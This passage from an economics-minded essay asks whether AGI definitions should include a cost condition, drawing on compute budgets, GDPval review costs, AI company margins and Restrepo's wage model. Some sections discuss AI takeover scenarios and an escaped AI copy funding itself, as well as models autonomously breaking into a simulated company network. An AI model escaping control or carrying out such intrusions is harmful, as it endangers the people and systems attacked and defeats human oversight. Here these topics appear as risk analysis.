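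Others might object that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a disaster, so growth should speed up first. Kokotajlo replies that accelerating the economy might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could well have learned enough to cause a point of no return. This is plausible, but the 30% figure is only his illustration, and he doesn't show that the dangerous abilities would come before the useful ones.

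Much of the essay counts against definitions based on growth, not against cost conditions. Factories take years to build, and rival states might keep their best AI to themselves, so growth could lag even if AI were nearly free. Only the scenarios with expensive systems bear on cost, and in those a few copies must outmanoeuvre governments and other institutions. People who doubt that intelligence alone can do this have good reason to worry less about an expensive AGI than about a million cheap ones.

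### Costs measured against a computing budget

An AI company deciding whether to run its own model can consider what share of its computing the model would need, rather than compare the cost with a wage. The AI Futures Project defines its forecasting milestones in terms of that share. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher is also as good as the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

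The table also includes an older milestone, the superhuman coder, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined in *Timelines Forecast*.

| Milestone | Computing allowed | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 5% of the company's | All of the company's coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 1% of the company's | All the choosing and interpreting of experiments |
| TED-AI | Half of all US computing for AI | Any 10% of US remote jobs at once |
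| Superhuman coder | 5% of the company's | The work of 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each 30 times as fast as the best one |

These limits can allow costs well above a wage. Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year on computing and has 2,000 coders, who each work 2,000 hours. Five percent of the budget is $2 billion, or $500 for each hour they work. An Automated Coder could therefore cost four times as much as a $120-an-hour engineer. The $1,000-an-hour system would be too expensive to qualify at this company, but it would just qualify at one with the same budget and half as many coders.

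With the same budget and staff, the older milestone is far stricter. The company would need 60,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. If the agents worked 2,000 hours a year, the company could pay no more than 56 cents for the amount of work that engineer does in an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic separately estimated how long it would take to get from human cost and speed to this standard. Lifland's median estimate was 6.9 months and Jurkovic's was 6 months, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 13.5 months. All three figures assume the 2024 rate of AI progress.

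The computing limit for TED-AI could be close to an ordinary wage per job. If half of US computing for AI cost $200 billion a year, and a tenth of the country's remote jobs were 4 million jobs, the limit would be $50,000 a year for each job. A milestone that covers the whole economy requires so many copies of the system that a limit on computing works much like a cost condition.

Computing budgets suit the AI Futures Project because it wants to know when AI will speed up AI research. A company will pay more than a salary for research that brings its next model forward by months. But it can't use all its computing to run AI researchers, because their experiments need computing too. In the project's model, computing for experiments becomes a bottleneck, so a company that used half its chips to run expensive AI researchers might learn less than one that used 1%.

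The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder more simply, as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition sets no fixed budget, so the company can weigh cost against value, which is the value rule applied to a whole department. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone was mid-2028, more than a year earlier than in the previous forecast.

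### What a high price prevents

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how a high running cost limits what a system can do. If a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computing on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, which would mean tens of thousands instead of the millions Amodei describes. Or the developer could keep all the copies and run them a hundredth as fast, so models that would have worked at 10 to 100 times human speed would work at human speed or slower.

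An expensive system also can't fund its own expansion through ordinary work, as a cheap one could, because the work would earn less than the system costs to run. If it costs $1,000 an hour, its owner has to keep finding tasks worth that much, and an escaped copy working at human speed would need $24,000 worth of computing a day. A sudden takeover by a huge population of AIs is therefore much less likely while the price stays high.

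A high running cost does less to prevent harm that takes only a few tasks. Ord points out that a user can use 1,000 times as much computing on a hard question as on an easy one, whereas a developer can't concentrate the benefits of a larger training run on one problem. Someone who stole a model to get help with a weapon wouldn't need to serve millions of customers, so the running cost might not stop them. But extra computing often stops improving the answers after a certain point, and going further takes new research.

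Price also affects who can use the best AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the street corner drink the same Coke. Ord thinks the era when everyone used the same AI is over, because companies now charge much more for the versions that compute the most. If only a few governments and companies can run the most capable systems, fewer people can misuse them, and terrorists are less likely to have access. But those governments and companies gain an advantage that nobody else can buy, and they can more easily maintain secrecy, so high cost is much less reassuring about a government that wants to stay in power.

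The protection also would not last long at recent rates. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, the $720 million operation would cost $55 million after one year and about $4 million after two. That leaves a little time for the demonstrations and safety research that Ord hopes for.

Restricting access to the best models may not add much time either. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. They were also much cheaper to run, and users could easily bypass their safeguards. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models made later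 in 2026.

### What the 2026 results cost

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The table gives the results and costs that Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

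| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost was $168, which would pay a $120-an-hour engineer for 84 minutes. The institute had needed five months to design, build and secure the network. So when this ability first appeared, it almost certainly cost far less than human experts would charge. Going from failure to success took a better model, and the next version did the same job for about 60% less.

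The $168 isn't the price of breaking into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even if a real attack cost 100 times as much, a small criminal group could pay the $16,800.

A large budget may matter for harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A state that badly wanted a result of that difficulty could try running the model for much longer, though more computing might stop helping before it succeeded.

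The cost of a given score on science and mathematics benchmarks has also fallen quickly. But those benchmarks consist of exam questions with known answers, so they measure a model's ability more than the value of its work. GPT-6 Astra cost more than people on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it produced only a test score.

None of these results shows an expensive system having a large effect on the world. The most worrying ability came from a cheap system, the opposite of what Kokotajlo's scenarios would suggest. A cost condition wouldn't have excluded GPT-6.2 Astra for its work on Zero Energy, though a definition that covers all human jobs would exclude it because it can't do some of them.

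The lack of examples is only weak evidence that expensive systems are harmless. An evaluator who spends a few hundred dollars per run can't find out what the model would do with $10 million. Ord suggests that regulators should assume a large computing budget when judging a model's capabilities. A government that spent $720 million on a month of secret work would also have little reason to publish the results.

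## Which costs and which wages to compare

A definition that relies on "human cost" has to specify which of the AI's costs to count, whether to measure them by the hour or by the finished task, whose wage to compare them with, and which year's wage to use. The same system can be far above or far below parity depending on these choices.

### What counts as the AI's cost

The narrowest measure of cost is running cost. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), which models how firms adopt AGI, uses a much broader measure, which includes software, hardware, deployment, monitoring, maintenance and integration.

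Training is the hardest cost to place. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion to train a model. If the model does a billion hours of work before something better replaces it, training adds $10 to the cost of each hour. If it does only a hundred million hours, training adds $100. With a running cost of $20 an hour, the total is $30 or $120, so against a wage of $50 the model reaches parity only if it sells well. (It would need to sell about 333 million hours, or 167,000 working years.)

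Counting training costs would make a system's status as AGI depend on how many customers it finds, which would be odd. Once the developer has trained the model, the $10 billion is already spent, so it doesn't affect whether another hour of the model's work is worth buying. That is a good reason to leave training costs out. Setup costs are different if each employer has to pay them again, as firms did with computer vision.

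Supervising and correcting an AI can cost far more than running it. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared AI's work with a professional's on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, without being told which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 at median US wages, while OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about 76 cents. But reviewing GPT-5's work took an expert 109 minutes, or $86, and the experts preferred it to the professional's only 39% of the time.

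Suppose a buyer lets GPT-5 try once, pays for a review, and has a professional do the task whenever GPT-5's version isn't better. The average cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

If the buyer instead keeps asking GPT-5 until a reviewer prefers the result, the cost is $86.76 / 0.39, or about $222. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic for tasks that GPT-5 can't do at all. The table shows each model's cost as a share of the professional's.

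| Model | How often experts preferred its work | Running cost only | One try, then a professional | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.02% | 111% | 189% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.08% | 94% | 82% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.21% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.21% | 85% | 61% |

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported OpenAI's headline result, that leading models were roughly a hundred times cheaper than experts, and noted that this excluded human input. With human input included, the largest saving in the table is 39%, and GPT-4o, the cheapest model to run, is the most expensive to use.

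Newer models need less correction, but checking still sets a minimum cost. A buyer who kept reviewing everything as carefully would spend $86 a task, about a quarter of the professional's price, even if the model were free and never made a mistake.

Most of the AI's cost in these examples is therefore wages. If every professional charged twice as much, GPT-5's cost would also nearly double, and it would be no closer to parity. Reviewers' wages could also rise on their own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this "verification cost disease", in which people who can check AI's work become scarce and their pay rises. If a review cost $172 and nothing else changed, repeated tries with GPT-5 would cost $443, more than the professional.

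Patwardhan and colleagues left out two other costs: the review of human work, which supervisors often do too, and disastrous mistakes. If 1% of the AI's tasks ended in a $20,000 mistake, the average cost per task would rise by $200, wiping out the saving. People also make expensive mistakes, so a fair comparison would count theirs.

### The provider's cost and the customer's price

A customer can see what an AI company charges but not what the work costs the company. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, or 38% of its $34 billion in costs. Those costs presumably include research and the training of future models, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI lost money on each answer.

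The comparison depends heavily on which costs are counted, as Anthropic's accounts show. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, so compute and infrastructure took 55 cents of each dollar. Third-quarter figures from the research firm Sacra work out to 58 cents, but this includes computing that didn't serve customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the same quarter, which implies costs of 89 cents. The 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* implies costs of only 15 cents. A piece of work that sells for $10 might therefore cost Anthropic $1.50, $5.80 or $8.90.

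A definition should use the provider's cost, where possible, rather than the price it charges. Otherwise a company could meet the definition sooner by selling at a loss, or later by charging a large markup. If the provider keeps its costs secret, the price of a similar model that many companies compete to host is probably the best substitute.

### An hour or a finished task

Comparing AI with an hourly wage requires the AI's cost for the amount of work a person does in an hour, as in Ord's figures, so somebody has to estimate how long a person would take. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to report their own times, which other experts then corrected.

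Comparing the price of a finished task is simpler. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at maximum effort. An engineer paid $120 an hour would earn that in about three and a half minutes. On GDPval tasks, Astra took 24 turns on average and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60, so Astra would still cost less per task at twice the price per turn.

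But an AI that is cheaper than people on average can still be more expensive on most tasks. The 1,320 tasks in the full GDPval set range in value from $8.53 to over $32,000, with a mean of $391 and a median of $147. If an AI did every task for $200 each, it would do the whole set for about half of what people would charge, but people would be cheaper on more than half of the tasks. A cost condition therefore has to specify whether AI must match people on the total or on each task. An employer could give the long tasks to the AI and keep a person for the short ones.

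The cost of a task should also include the time someone spends explaining it. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A longtime employee might have needed only the shorter instructions.

### Whose wage

A fixed sum, such as the Future Fund's $25 an hour, is easy to check but doesn't reflect the difference between a lawyer's pay and a cleaner's. The wage for the specific job is closer to what an employer would consider, but it varies by country. Suppose an AI does bookkeeping for $15 an hour, while bookkeepers earn $25 in one country and $5 in another. The AI has passed cost parity in the first country but costs three times as much as a bookkeeper in the second.

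If the work can be done remotely, an employer in the richer country might also be able to hire the $5 bookkeeper. The relevant wage is then the lowest one that gets work of the same standard, wherever the worker lives. For work that must be done in person, such as nursing on a hospital ward, the relevant wage is the local one, because the employer has to pay it.

The choice of country may not matter for long. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, AI that costs $25 an hour will cost $1 about 15 months later. If costs fall more slowly, parity by a worldwide standard could come years later.

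Employers pay for benefits, recruitment, training and office space as well as wages. If the AI's cost includes setup and supervision, the person's should too. Using median wages probably also makes the $361 in GDPval too low, because the professionals had 14 years of experience on average and would normally charge more.

### How AI could change the wage

The year chosen for the comparison matters because capable AI would change what people earn. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which wages end up tied to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker.

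Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. There is no cost condition, so the amount can be absurdly large. For each kind of work, the quantity done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

*L* is the work people do, *Q* is the computing devoted to it, and *α* is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that *α* becomes finite for all work and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling the economy's labor and computing doubles its output.

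Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of that work or the work becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo suggests energy production and logistics as examples. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed level without limiting the rest of the economy.

If only people did a bottleneck job, the rest of the economy would eventually outgrow them, and their work would become so valuable that it was worth spending computing on it. Once computing does part of every bottleneck job, hiring another person simply frees some computing for use elsewhere. If an engineer's hour of work would otherwise take 100 units of computing, that hour is worth the price of 100 units. In a competitive market, the engineer's wage therefore becomes

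*W* = *A* × *α*

where *A* is the price of a unit of computing. (For someone who can do several kinds of work, *α* refers to the one that takes the most computing.) But *A* × *α* is also what it costs to have AI do the same work, so AI and the engineer cost the same, whatever that cost is. If replacing the engineer takes $50 of computing an hour, the engineer earns $50. If it takes $1,000, the engineer earns $1,000. A cost condition that uses current wages is met either way, so it can't distinguish a cheap system from a very expensive one.

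The $1,000-an-hour system could reach parity without getting any cheaper if a booming economy raised engineers' pay from $120 an hour to $1,000. Restrepo finds that when a shortage of computing slows automation, a worker's most demanding job is automated only once the wage has reached the cost of the computing.

When automating a job depends mainly on better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly. An engineer might earn $120 because no machine can do the job, and then $50 as soon as one can do it for $50. This is a problem for a definition that requires machines to be cheaper than workers, like the one in Katja Grace's surveys, because AI would meet it just before the pay cut but not just after.

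Supplementary work causes the opposite problem. In Restrepo's model, people may keep some of these jobs because their wages are lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. AI would then never reach parity with their current wages. A definition that required parity on every task might never be met, even if nearly all income went to the owners of computing.

For these reasons a cost condition should use wages from before AI changed them, much as Karnofsky's definition refers to the jobs of 2016.

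Using an old wage doesn't solve every problem, however. Restrepo also proves that total wages, measured by what they can buy, would be at least as high as in an economy without AGI. The proof supposes that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they produced more there than they added to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

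If all work is a bottleneck, wages equal the cost of replacing people with computing. Replacing the whole workforce at its most demanding work would then cost at least as much as the old wage bill. AI would never look cheap, even compared with the old wages, because the price of computing in the model depends on what computing can earn. The owner of a chip that can do $120 worth of engineering an hour can charge nearly $120 an hour for it, even if the chip costs $2 an hour to build and power. So a cost condition also has to count what computing costs to supply and leave out the extra its owners can charge when it is scarce. Scarcity is already raising costs. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed its lower margin in the third quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

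### Where the model might fail

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that labor and computing are the only things that limit output. If rare minerals are scarce too, people in the zone without AGI would have to compete for them, and workers could end up worse off. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in this case, but thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of such resources. Thompson and colleagues also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Workers who gain from that change might still lose if today's partly automated economy became fully automated.

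They also expect AI to remain more expensive than people at many tasks for a long time. For some computer vision tasks, they estimate human labor would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Until enough computing is available to take over a job, the wage for that job is not tied to the cost of computing. They also cited a best AI score of 16% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a sign of how much computing some abilities might need, but that example is outdated because the best models now score over 95%.

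*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people could keep essential physical jobs indefinitely if no amount of computing can replace them, or if the supply of computing stops growing. This is right, but each condition contradicts one of Restrepo's premises. The paper also says Restrepo assumes that all types of task cost the same to automate, but *α* in his model already varies by type of work.

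By Restrepo's figures, the world is far from the end of this process. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, so all those computers would match at most 100,000 brains. AI may need much less computing than a brain for many jobs, but cost parity at current wages is not yet guaranteed.

### Jobs that AI could do better

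People might keep their jobs even if AI were better at all of them. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues this from comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do what it is best at relative to the other things it could do. He begins by describing technologists who are certain that AI will put many people out of work.

In Smith's example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the AI sees the patient, the world gives up $2,000 of engineering for a $1,000 appointment. If the human doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200.

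An AI's medical appointment could pass or fail a cost condition, depending on which cost the definition uses. The electricity and chips might cost a few cents, far less than the doctor. At the price an engineering firm would pay for the same computing, the appointment costs up to $2,000. If a definition used that price, AI could be better than people at everything and still fail the cost condition for most jobs.

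The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Computing is such a limit because human brains don't use any, but energy and land aren't, because people need them too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and human effort they required became more valuable for other purposes, and their numbers collapsed. Smith's new introduction to the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* stressed this condition and recommended legal limits on the energy and land that data centers can use.

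Even where the argument holds, it doesn't guarantee good pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that it doesn't show what wages will be or how many jobs there will be, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that wages could fall below what people need to live on. Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible, but he is optimistic because he thinks the value of AI's best uses will keep rising as society gets richer.

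Restrepo's model gives a reason to doubt this. More computing makes society richer, but it also means there is more computing to go around, so its price levels off. Once the most valuable engineering is done, the extra computing goes to medicine as well. If there were so many AI doctors that their appointments were worth only $50, the human doctor's would be worth $10, since it is a fifth as good. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage. (Wages do keep rising in the version of the model where AGI also advances science, though more slowly than output.)

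### A model cost condition

The following wording settles all four choices:

AI meets the cost condition for an occupation when it can do a representative set of the occupation's tasks as well as a competent worker, at a total cost no higher than that of employing people in the United States to do them in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The AI's cost includes the cost of supplying computing, failed attempts, setup for each employer, and the time people spend on instructions, checking and correction. It excludes the cost of training the model. People may redo at most one task in ten.

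In 2024, AI agents could not yet do much professional work, and detailed US wage figures exist for that year. The last sentence addresses a loophole created by including correction in the cost. With the GDPval figures, a model breaks even if its work is good enough 24% of the time, so it could pass the cost test while professionals did three-quarters of the tasks.

Suppose a software project takes an engineer 40 hours and costs $4,800, or $120 an hour. An AI uses $100 of computing for each hour of human work it replaces, but each attempt also needs five hours of checking, which costs $600, and only 80% of attempts succeed. A finished project therefore costs ($4,000 + $600) / 0.8, or $5,750, which is more than the engineer costs. To reach parity, the AI's computing cost would have to fall to $81 for each hour of human work replaced.

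Applying the condition still takes a good deal of judgment, both in setting a competent worker's standard and in choosing the tasks. The experts who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and an AI that writes reports cheaply may be expensive to use for the other work they involve. Adjusting for inflation will also get harder if AI makes some goods almost free and others scarce.

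The amount of checking needed depends on what could go wrong. Five hours may be enough for a company's internal scheduling tool. A firm that makes software for hospital equipment might require 20 hours, and then the computing would have to cost no more than $36 an hour.
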